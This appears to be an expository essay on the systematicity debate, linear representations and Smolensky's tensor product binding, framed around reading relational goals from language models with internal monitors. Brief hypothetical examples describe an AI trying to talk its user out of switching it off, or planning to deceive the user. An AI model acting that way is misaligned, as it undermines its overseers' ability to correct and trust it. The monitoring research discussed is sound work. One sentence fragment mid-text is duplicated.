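# The systematicity debate and the reading of relational goals in neural networks

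## Relational goals, and why a list of concepts cannot state one

"The model protects the user" and "the user protects the model" contain the same concepts and differ only in who protects whom. As goals for an AI system, they would lead to different conduct. A system with the first goal might refuse to pass a user's medical records to a stranger, while one with the second might try to talk its user out of switching it off. Each is a *relational goal*, meaning that its content depends on which thing fills which role.

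Anyone who checks a trained system needs to tell the two goals apart, but its behaviour may not be enough, because both goals are compatible with the same helpful answers as long as nobody proposes to switch the system off. Some researchers therefore want to read a system's internal state directly. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that would inspect a language model while it runs, before any output appears. The paper points out that most of the propositions that matter for safety are relational, and contrasts "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model". A monitor limited to the set {model, user, plan, deceive} would give the same reading for both. In the three language models tested, a simple classifier identified who fills which role almost perfectly from the full internal state, but performed close to chance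 on the small part of it that earlier researchers had proposed for monitoring.

### What there is to read inside a network

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a neural network as a large number of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the value of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and usually squeezes the total into some range. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights, while the activations change with every input. The activations at one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions in this space to sliders, each of which can have its own setting for a given input.

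In what *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation, one unit would stand for *user* and another for *model*, and a reader could check which of them were active. The paper recommends a *distributed representation* instead, in which a pattern over many units stands for each thing and each unit takes part in representing many things. A network that uses this scheme generalises automatically. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the effects of the chimpanzee pattern and also those of every similar pattern, including the one for gorillas. But a single unit seldom has a meaning that a reader could look up.

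Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer maintains a vector called the *residual stream* at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream by a linear projection and adds its output back to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is a natural place to look for a model's concepts because the layers pass information to one another only through it.

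### Concepts as directions that add up

The individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, as Elhage and colleagues note, and rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions instead of coordinates, and most of them work under some form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the view that a network encodes concepts as directions that add up in its activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as follows. Take the concepts C₁ to Cₙ that are present in an input, and let each concept Cᵢ have a vector cᵢ. The network's hidden state h is then the sum

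h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) represents h as a weighted sum of concept vectors, in which each coefficient measures how strongly its concept is present. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of h with a concept's vector approximately recovers that concept's coefficient. A space has many more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a network can in principle hold more concepts than it has units, provided that only a few are present at a time. Researchers call this superposition.

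The hypothesis owes much of its appeal to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words, in which *king* minus *queen* came out close to *man* minus *woman*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its later history and are rather sceptical about its standing as a hypothesis. The strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, has counterexamples. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature in one model isn't linear doesn't show that the others aren't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really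 a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation. People still use the idea, and two of the most common tools for reading a network's concepts depend on it.

The first tool is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input for some property, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. Success shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information. It does not show that the network uses the information, and failure can mean that the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Neel Nanda and others probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint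 of the player to move, reached 99 per cent. The activations represented the stones by their relation to the players rather than by colour.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then interpret each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. They used this method to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and when they increased its activation, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. However, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear baselines.

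Both tools work well for questions of the form "is this concept present?". A relational goal asks for more than that.

### The same sum for opposite goals

Suppose that a network has just two dimensions to spare for the participants, and that the vector for *model* is (1, 2) and the vector for *user* is (3, 1). For "the model protects the user" the hypothesis in its simple form gives

(1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3),

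and for "the user protects the model" it gives

(3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3).

Adding a vector for *protects* does not distinguish the two sentences. If that vector lies on a third axis, as (0, 0, 1), both sentences become (4, 3, 1).

A reader who knows the two vectors can still tell from this total that *model* and *user* are both present, because the only way to build (4, 3) is to take each vector once. But the reader cannot tell who protects whom. A better probe would not help, because any probe, linear or nonlinear, is a function and gives the same output for the same total. More dimensions would not help either, because addition ignores order in any number of dimensions. A representation that records which concepts are present but not how they are related is called a *bag of concepts*.

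Using the weights to encode who protects whom would make them ambiguous, because they already record how strongly a concept is present or, on a reading that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions, how confident the network is that it is present at all. If the one who protects counted double, the first sentence would become (5, 5) and the second (7, 4), which would distinguish them. But a reader who found (5, 5) could not tell whether the model was the one protecting or the text mentioned the model with more emphasis.

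The same difficulty arises outside goals and language. McCoy and colleagues point out that 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a duck perched on a capybara, and adding up the concepts in that scene gives the same sum as for a capybara perched on a duck.

Trained networks do better than a bag on at least some tasks. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and every network reached perfect accuracy. These networks pack a whole sequence into one vector before they produce any output. If that vector had held only a bag of numbers, 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have led to the same output. The vector must also have encoded the order of the numbers, and the interesting question is how it did so.

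### Roles, fillers and the binding problem

Three terms help describe what the sum leaves out. A *role* is a position in a structure, such as agent (the one who acts), patient (the one acted upon) or second item in a list. A *filler* is the thing that occupies a role. *Binding* is an operation that joins a filler to its role and records the pairing. In "the model protects the user", *model* fills the agent role and *user* fills the patient role. In "the user protects the model", the fillers swap places but the roles stay the same. The *binding problem* is how a neural network can join separate pieces of information, such as a thing and its position, and preserve the pairing. Cognitive scientists have discussed it since at least the early 1980s, usually in relation to the brain.

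This is hardly a problem for a conventional computer. It stores "the model protects the user" as a string of symbols in which "the model" is literally a part, in a definite place, and a program can go to that place and read what is there. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this property to distinguish two views of the mind. *Classical* architectures operate on symbols that have other symbols as parts, while *connectionist* architectures consist of units or groups of units that excite and inhibit one another.

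Their illustration compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape and a rule that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape. The rule works by picking out the "A" contained in "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" which, when active, activates a linked node labelled "A". The first node's label has parts but the node itself does not, and the machine would run the same way if someone swapped all the labels.

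Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that it makes no difference if each node is really a pattern over a thousand units. Such a pattern has parts in the sense that a photograph has pixels, but it has no *constituents*, parts that have their own meaning and contribute it to the meaning of the whole, as "Mary" does in "John loves Mary". They use this contrast to argue that human thought must rest on a classical architecture, since anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

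They also considered an obvious repair, which is to give each pairing of a concept and a role its own concept. The network would have *model-as-agent*, *user-as-patient* and so on in place of *model* and *user*, and the two sentences about protection would no longer have the same sum. But this repair cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Both have the features *John-as-agent*, *Bill-as-agent*, *Mary-as-patient*, *Sally-as-patient*, *loves* and *hates*. To tell them apart, the network would need features such as *agent of a loving of Mary*, and the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language.

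McCoy and colleagues also doubt that language models store every pairing as a separate item, because that would take such a large vocabulary. But simple sentences need only a modest number of pairings. Zhang and McCoy used a set of test sentences in which any of 77 occupations could be subject or object, and 154 pair concepts would cover those. So the number of pairings alone does not rule out separate features in a real network, at least for the most common roles.

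Hinton and colleagues had proposed another solution in 1986, which was to set aside a separate group of units for each role. The pattern for chimpanzees goes into the agent group and the pattern for onions into the patient group. With the vectors used above, and the agent's two numbers written first, "the model protects the user" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and the reverse becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). The two goals now have different vectors, and the first two numbers identify the agent. Vectors can therefore represent roles, and Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, do so much more generally.

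The numbers that represent the agent were chosen in advance in that example, but a language model's training only rewards good predictions and doesn't specify how the residual stream is arranged. Training might produce something like the example's arrangement, but stretched and rotated, so that a reader who found the right transformation could identify the agent from any vector. Or it might assign (7, 0) to "the model protects the user" and (2, 5) to "the user protects the model", two patterns that differ but have no part representing the user or the role of protector. A classifier could learn to separate those two, but what it learned would be useless for "the auditor protects the model". Do the vectors of trained networks contain readable role-filler structure, or only a blend?

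## The systematicity argument against neural networks

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from what people can think to how their thoughts must be structured. They concluded that thoughts have constituents, while the representations in a connectionist network do not. Their argument was about the human mind, so it did not depend on a network that could hold a conversation, which nobody had at the time. If they were right, a network that handles "the model protects the user" and "the user protects the model" as flexibly as people do must contain something like symbols, and someone examining the network could hope to find them.

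### From what people can think to how thoughts are built

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with their opponents on a good deal. Both sides held that the mind has states that represent the world, and both accepted that one can build a classical machine out of simple units. They disagreed about whether mental representations have other representations as parts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
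2. This is a law and not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it and not merely allow it.
3. Constituents explain it. The two thoughts have the same parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
4. The representations in a connectionist network have no constituents.
5. So connectionism is either wrong about the mind or only describes the machinery on which a classical mind runs.

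They use a phrase book to illustrate what they mean by a law. Suppose you learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book. You might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because you can learn any entry without learning the rest. Nobody knows their native language this way. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, and can know the word "cat" without ever having heard of a deciduous conifer, so systematicity has to come from the grammar.

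A grammar would produce this systematicity. Suppose English has a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and a speaker who has mastered the rule and the words can understand all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this argument to thought. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so a person who understands both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts. The only explanation they can find is that the two mental representations, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts.

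To count as classical, a system must use the structure of its expressions as well as contain them. For example, a classical machine's rule for inferring P from "P and Q" works however complicated P is, so it can derive "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally. On their view, the brain must have physical states that correspond to the symbols and to their arrangement, and those states must cause the behaviour.

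A network with one node for each thought can have a node for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this policy explains nothing about natural minds. An explanation would need a mechanism that ensures every network with the first node also has the second, and the only one they knew of was classical structure. They make the same objection to networks that have a separate feature for each pairing of a concept and a role. Besides requiring many features, this scheme makes *John-as-agent* no more closely related to *John-as-patient* than to *has-a-handle*, so a mind could easily have one of the John features without the other.

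### Productivity, compositionality and inference

Systematicity has three close relatives, and critics of the argument sometimes attack one of them by mistake.

*Productivity* is the capacity to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences. The nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built adds clause after clause about a dog, a cat and a rat, yet people follow it easily and could keep extending it. Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that thought is productive, but they don't rest their case on it because the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had denied that this capacity is essential to human thinking. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity avoids this dispute because it can be shown with short sentences that everyone understands, and a creature that could think only a hundred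 thoughts might still be systematic.

A language is *compositional* to the extent that each word contributes about the same meaning to every expression in which it occurs. For example, a brown cow is brown and is a cow, and a red square is red and is a square. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception, because its meaning can't be worked out from the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket". Without compositionality, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" could have the same parts and still have unrelated meanings. Compositionality also matters for reading a network's goals. If the network's representation of *protects* meant one thing with the model as agent and another with the user as agent, a reader who had learned to recognise it in one sentence would misread it in the other.

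The systematicity of inference, or *inferential coherence*, means that someone who can draw one inference can draw others of the same logical form. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it when the sentence lists three or four people. A network with a separate node for each premise could draw the inference from sentences with two or four names but fail with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that it could even draw the inference only from premises it had acquired on a Tuesday.

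### How systematic people are

Fodor and Pylyshyn say that nobody can plausibly deny that linguistic capacities are systematic. But some philosophers have denied that thought is systematic, and others have complained that they don't understand the claim.

The complaint has some force, because it isn't obvious which thoughts count as variants of one another. Exchanging "John" and "the girl" gives a new thought. Exchanging the parts of "the dog slept all night" gives "all night slept the dog", which is either the same thought in poetic order or no thought at all. One could allow exchanges only between parts of the same kind. But if two parts are of the same kind just when a mind can exchange them, the claim is only that minds can exchange whatever they can exchange. To give it content, we have to define the kinds in some other way, for instance by counting people, animals and machines as possible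 agents and patients of the same relations. With that restriction, the claim is hard to deny for loving, chasing and protecting, which is enough for relational goals.

hard to deny for loving, chasing and protecting, and a relational goal needs no more than that.

Natural languages are less regular than the examples suggest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that it is uncertain how compositional English is, though they think people exaggerate the exceptions. For example, "good" seems to mean different things in "good book", "good rest" and "good fight", but on their account it always means, roughly, that something answers to our interest in things of its kind.

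Fodor and Pylyshyn also claim that animals are systematic. An unsystematic animal might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They admit that this is an empirical question, but bet that such gaps are rare outside special cases such as recognising the shape of a predator.

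*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from comparative psychology to show that behaviour can be misleading here. An experimenter shows an animal a pair of items, such as two red shapes, then lets it choose between a pair of blue shapes and a pair with one red shape and one blue. Researchers took choosing the blue pair as evidence that the animal understood sameness. Mike Young and others then found that certain animals solved the task without reasoning about the relation between the items, by responding instead to the entropy of the set, a measure of how varied its items are.

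### Whether classical machines guarantee it

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, whose book *The Systematicity Arguments* appeared in 2003, objected that a classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. A machine might build sentences from a subject phrase, a verb and an object phrase, with "John" as its only subject phrase and "the girl" as its only object phrase. This machine is fully classical, because it manipulates symbols that have other symbols as parts and its rules respond to their arrangement. Yet it can produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

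Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation avoids this outcome by assuming a single class of noun phrases that can fill either position. In a footnote, they cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject phrases and object phrases as different in structure. That is a good reason to make the assumption about children, but the assumption is still an addition to the classical architecture.

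Aizawa's objection therefore defeats the claim that constituents are sufficient for systematicity, but the classical theory still needs fewer assumptions than a network with a node for each thought. The theory covers every noun and verb with one assumption about noun phrases, while the network needs a new assumption for every pair of thoughts. A network could share this advantage if it used the same pattern for *John* in both roles.

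### Explaining systematicity or implementing a classical machine

The last step of the argument applies to such a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as an account of how the brain carries out symbolic processing. They mention the VAX, a computer of the time, which was physically a network of elements that passed on excitation and switched state near a threshold. But at the level at which it processed representations, it was a conventional machine with stored symbols. A network of this sort *implements* a classical architecture. Its units explain how the machine works, but a psychologist would explain its thinking in terms of the symbols and would learn no more from the units than from the biochemistry of neurons.

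Vegner and colleagues note that the 1988 paper does not explicitly pose a challenge, and that Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin described its argument as one in 1990. In its sharpened form, the challenge is that connectionists either cannot explain why thought is systematic, and so lack an adequate theory of the mind, or explain it by implementing a classical architecture, and so offer no alternative to the classical theory. This dilemma works only if thought is systematic, so its defenders have put much of their effort into defining systematicity precisely. Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by binding roles to fillers in vectors, and Fodor and McLaughlin replied that such vectors have no genuine constituents.

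If networks only implement the old theory of the mind, that would disappoint a connectionist who hoped for a new one, but it would be very good news for anyone who wants to read a network's goals. At some level of description, the network would contain one symbol for whoever protects and another for whoever is protected, and the remaining task would be to find out how it encodes them. This could still be hard, just as an engineer who measured the voltages in a VAX computer would not get far without knowing how it stored its symbols. But goals could be much harder to read in a network that was systematic without having constituents, because there might be no separate part of its state that identified the protector.

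The demand for a mechanism also looks different now, because training might make networks systematic, whereas in 1988 a connectionist could only stipulate that they were. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, discuss two ways of getting networks to generalise to new combinations. One is to build a suitable bias into the architecture. The other is *metalearning*, in which a network trains on many small tasks and so learns how to learn new ones. They suggest that a language model's training on text works partly as metalearning, since text constantly presents familiar words in new combinations. If that is right, training is a mechanism of the required kind, though weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because it makes systematic networks likely, given suitable data, but doesn't exclude unsystematic ones.

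### A harder demand

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, thinks that the debate has settled on too thin a notion of systematicity. He distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought", and his earlier draft, *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, already separates the systematicity of thinkable contents from the systematicity of thinking. He argues that the supposed conflict between systematicity and connectionism loses its force once we distinguish these senses.

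An older and more demanding ideal of systematicity remains. In this sense, a systematic thinker not only recombines constituents but also tries to bring its thoughts into one body that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. Queloz calls achieving this the "hard systematicity challenge" and holds that connectionist models still haven't met it. However, he doesn't want systematicity everywhere. In his view, how much of it we need from an AI model, and when, depends on why we want thought to be systematic.

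A language model could easily satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition and fail Queloz's. It might understand "the model protects the user" and "the user protects the model" equally well, but act on the first in one conversation and on the second in the next. A monitor's correct reading of the goal in the first conversation would then provide little information about the goal in the second. Even a perfect solution to the problem of constituents would therefore not settle how stable a goal is, but this open question is no reason to doubt that the constituents exist.

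### What networks do in tests

Computer scientists have mostly treated the 1988 argument as a prediction about behaviour, which they can test by training a network on some combinations and trying it on others. The difficulty of the test depends on which combinations they hold back. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system with *weak* systematicity can handle new sentences if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position during training. *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. A system with *strong* systematicity can handle words in positions where they never appeared during training. If "auditor" appeared in training only in sentences like "the model protects the auditor", a network would need strong systematicity to handle "the auditor protects the model".

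Popular benchmarks are often easier than they seem. SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, contains 20,910 commands built from thirteen words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as three walking steps for "walk thrice". In one version, the experimenters withhold a random portion of the commands from training. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when 98 per cent are withheld, every test command without an "and" still turns up in the training set about eight times on average, and they suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity. In a stricter version, "run" appears in training only on its own, and the network then has to interpret "run twice and jump". But other researchers have argued that a network can do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks and no structured representations.

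Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023. They trained a small transformer by metalearning and reported that it generalised to new combinations much as people do. The result countered the old claim that standard networks could not behave systematically, at least for one artificial task, but it didn't explain how the network generalised this way.

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) examines the inner workings of a model of this type to find out. The model has two layers that read the input and two that write the answer. In each episode it reads a few examples that define an invented language, then answers a question in that language. Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the examples include "B S D", which translates as *pink blue pink*. The model has to work out what the function S does with the symbols on either side of it, then apply S to "A S B".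 The right answer is *blue red blue*. After training on 10,000 episodes, the model reached 94 per cent accuracy on 2,000 others, none of which repeated a whole combination of meanings and functions from training.

The researchers traced this ability to a handful of *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. The heads carry out three steps:

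1. They replace the colours in the example with positions. Pink is the meaning of D, which comes third in "B S D", and blue is the meaning of B, which comes first. So *pink blue pink* becomes *third, first, third*.
2. They attach the positions in the question to new colours. In "A S B", A comes first and B third, so red now goes with *first* and blue with *third*.
3. They go through the pattern *third, first, third* and write down the colour that goes with each position, which gives *blue red blue*.

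Tang and colleagues tested this account by disabling heads and editing activations, and the model's answers changed as they had predicted. The circuit keeps position and identity separate and applies the same pattern of positions to whatever symbols occupy them, without storing a description of what S means.

This is very close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionist networks lacked. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers, and the operation depends on the roles alone. The circuit emerged from training a standard architecture on suitable examples, and nobody designed it. A defender of the 1988 argument could reply that the network implements a small classical machine, and that seems a fair description for this task.

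This result is hard to extend to a language model's goals, partly because the network is tiny and the task artificial. Another reason is that a transformer receives each token's position as part of its input, and in this task the position gave the model the role. In English, a word's position often doesn't determine its role. "The model protects the user" and "the user is protected by the model" put the model in different places but give it the same role. A network that understands both sentences has to identify the agent, and the circuit for S is no evidence of how it would record the result.

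Research on larger language models has concentrated on grammar. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an experiment on models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated the two. Because the experimenters controlled the training data, they could rule out that the models had seen similar sentences before.

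*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more negative conclusion. Murphy and colleagues call the model they tested o3, but they used o3-mini at its high-effort setting. Both are OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025 and the full o3 in April, so the results concern a small model from early 2025 and are no guide to what current systems can do.

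The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but has no clear meaning. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. Given a list of sixteen sentences, it rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones but also three of the five grammatical ones. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deep learning is reaching a limit in compositionality.

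Their evidence is too weak to support that. They ran each prompt three times, report only simple counts, and describe their report as preliminary. Most of the prompts also test whether the model can judge or explain grammar, which is a different skill from understanding who did what. The model did well on some prompts closer to the present subject. Given "Professors were mean but teachers were nice, they were likely moody", it reasonably identified who "they" were, and did so again with the clauses in the opposite order. Getting both right is easier if the model has paired each group with its own description.

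In one of the failures, o3-mini accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. People also struggle with sentences that nest one clause inside another in this way. When Rumelhart and McClelland used that fact against productivity, Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences put a heavy load on memory and reveal little about what people know. If that defence applies to people, it should also apply to o3-mini.

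### Why good behaviour does not reveal the code

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a case that Russin and colleagues retell. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know what each name and predicate means and combine them. Another might have learned a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. Both would use the language in the same way. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker understood it in combination with the other predicates. Only the first speaker would, because the second would not have learned the other sentences containing that name.

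That test is a good one, and modern benchmarks do roughly the same thing. It can provide evidence that a speaker has some way of recombining parts, but it doesn't show what the parts look like inside the speaker's head. Someone trying to read a neural network's goals needs to know how the network represents those parts.

Take the arrangement that sets aside two numbers for the agent and two for the patient, so that "the model protects the user" is (1, 2, 3, 1) and the reverse is (3, 1, 1, 2). Now suppose that a second network stores the sums of the corresponding numbers, followed by their differences. The two sentences become

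(1 + 3, 2 + 1, 1 − 3, 2 − 1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

and

(3 + 1, 1 + 2, 3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (4, 3, 2, −1).

The second network keeps all the information. Adding each sum to its corresponding difference and halving the result recovers the agent, which is (1, 2) in the first case and (3, 1) in the second. If its next layer begins with that calculation, the second network will behave exactly like the first on every sentence, including those with names it has never seen, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. But someone who inspected the first two numbers would find the agent in the first network and only a bag of concepts in the second.

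A linear probe on all four numbers would work for either arrangement, because it can undo sums and differences. A network could also use a nonlinear code that its later layers could reverse, and a linear probe might then fail even though the network behaved perfectly.

Vegner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about systematic *representations*, while most later studies measured systematic *behaviour*. If a network can pass a test by using shortcuts, we learn nothing about its representations when it passes. Those who accept the 1988 argument can treat success on a sound test as evidence of systematic representations, but anyone who doubts it will want to examine the representations directly. A network that behaved systematically on a sound test but lacked systematic representations would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's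 argument.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a network may correctly represent who protects whom in its early layers and then garble this information before producing an answer. A monitor with access to those layers could then read a proposition that the network's output gets wrong.

A network may not use the information that a researcher can decode from it with a probe, so Millière and Buckner give more weight to experiments that change the activations and observe the effect. In one, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. An equivalent experiment for relational goals would swap the fillers of *agent* and *patient* inside a network and check whether it then behaved as though the user were protecting the model. To make that swap, an experimenter needs a hypothesis about how a single vector could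 hold both pairings of role and filler at once.

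## Binding roles to fillers with tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, worked out such a hypothesis in the late 1980s. He outlined it in a 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, and gave the full theory in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky agreed with them that networks must represent structures such as sentences and trees. But he did not want a network that merely ran a symbolic program, because he expected it to be as brittle as the program.

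His proposal, the *tensor product representation*, is a sum of outer products, one for each filler vector and its role vector. The *outer product* of two vectors, written with ⊗, is the grid of numbers you get by multiplying each number in one vector by each number in the other.

### Building the representation

The construction has four steps:

1. Describe the structure as a set of pairs. For "the model protects the user", these are *model* with agent and *user* with patient.
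2. Choose a vector for every filler and every role. We can keep model = (1, 2) and user = (3, 1), and add agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1).
3. Take the outer product of each filler with its role. The grid has a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role.
4. Add up the grids, entry by entry.

For fillers f₁ to fₙ in roles r₁ to rₙ, the result is

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

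"The model protects the user" becomes

```
model ⊗ agent     user ⊗ patient       T
    1  0               3  3           4  3
    2  0       +       1  1      =    3  1
```

and "the user protects the model" becomes

```
user ⊗ agent      model ⊗ patient      T
    3  0               1  1           4  1
    1  0       +       2  2      =    3  2
```

The example omits the verb, which would need its own role and a third column. A network would hold each grid as the activations of four units and need not contain separate vectors for *model* or *agent*.

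The first column is (4, 3) in both grids, the same sum the two sentences had before roles were added, so a reader who sees only that column sees a bag of concepts. The second column is (3, 1) in one grid and (1, 2) in the other, and the four numbers in each grid together encode who protects whom. Something similar may explain why Dawlah and colleagues could read the roles from a language model's full state but not from a small part of it.

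Smolensky interprets each entry in the grid as a conjunction of a filler feature and a role feature. Suppose the first number in a role vector stands for taking part in an event and the second for being affected by it. An agent, (1, 0), takes part without being affected, while a patient, (1, 1), takes part and is affected. The first column is the sum of the filler vectors for everyone who takes part, so it is the same for both sentences. The second column contains only the filler vector for whoever is affected.

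Other role vectors give arrangements described earlier. With agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the columns become (1, 2) and (3, 1), which is Hinton's scheme of a separate group of units for each role. With agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1), they become (4, 3) and (−2, 1), the code that stores sums and differences. If every role and filler vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each pairing has its own unit, as in the scheme with a separate feature for *model-as-agent*. Smolensky found that nearly all earlier ways of representing structure in networks were special cases of his. One was the input to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. This input had seven groups of units, one for each letter position, and each group had one unit for every letter.

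### Recovering a filler

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role from T. To find the agent, we need a vector whose inner product is 1 with the agent's role vector and 0 with the patient's. The vector (1, −1) has this property, since

(1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.

Multiplying the grid by (1, −1) subtracts the second column from the first. For "the model protects the user", this gives (4, 3) − (3, 1) = (1, 2), which is *model*. For "the user protects the model", it gives (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1), which is *user*. Multiplying by the unbinding vector for the patient, (0, 1), gives the second column.

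This works exactly whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

*Unbinding vectors exist.* Let R be the matrix whose columns are the role vectors, and suppose that RᵀRx = 0 for some list of weights x. Then xᵀRᵀRx, which is the squared length of Rx, is also 0, so Rx = 0. Rx is the sum of the role vectors with weights x, and the role vectors are independent, so every weight must be zero. So RᵀR has an inverse, and we can define U = R(RᵀR)⁻¹. Then UᵀR is the identity matrix, so the columns u₁ to uₙ of U satisfy rᵢ · uⱼ = 1 when i = j and rᵢ · uⱼ = 0 otherwise.

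*They recover the fillers.* Multiplying T by uⱼ gives

T uⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ,

because every term except the j-th is multiplied by zero.

The proof holds for any fillers. If we introduce an auditor with the vector (2, 2), the grid for "the auditor protects the model" has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 2). Subtracting the second column from the first gives (2, 2), so the same unbinding vector recovers the new filler. The systematicity argument required this kind of generalisation, which follows from using the same vector for a filler in every role and the same vector for a role with every filler.

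The reader has to know the role vectors. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues note in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) that with independent roles, the sum splits into role-filler pairs in only one way. But this is true only for a fixed set of role vectors. Someone who wrongly assumed agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1) would read the agent of "the model protects the user" as (4, 3), which is neither *model* nor *user*.

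Each role must also have a single filler for unbinding to recover that filler's vector. In "the model and the auditor protect the user", unbinding the agent gives (1, 2) + (2, 2) = (3, 4), the sum of the two agents' vectors, and the reader has to work out which agents were added.

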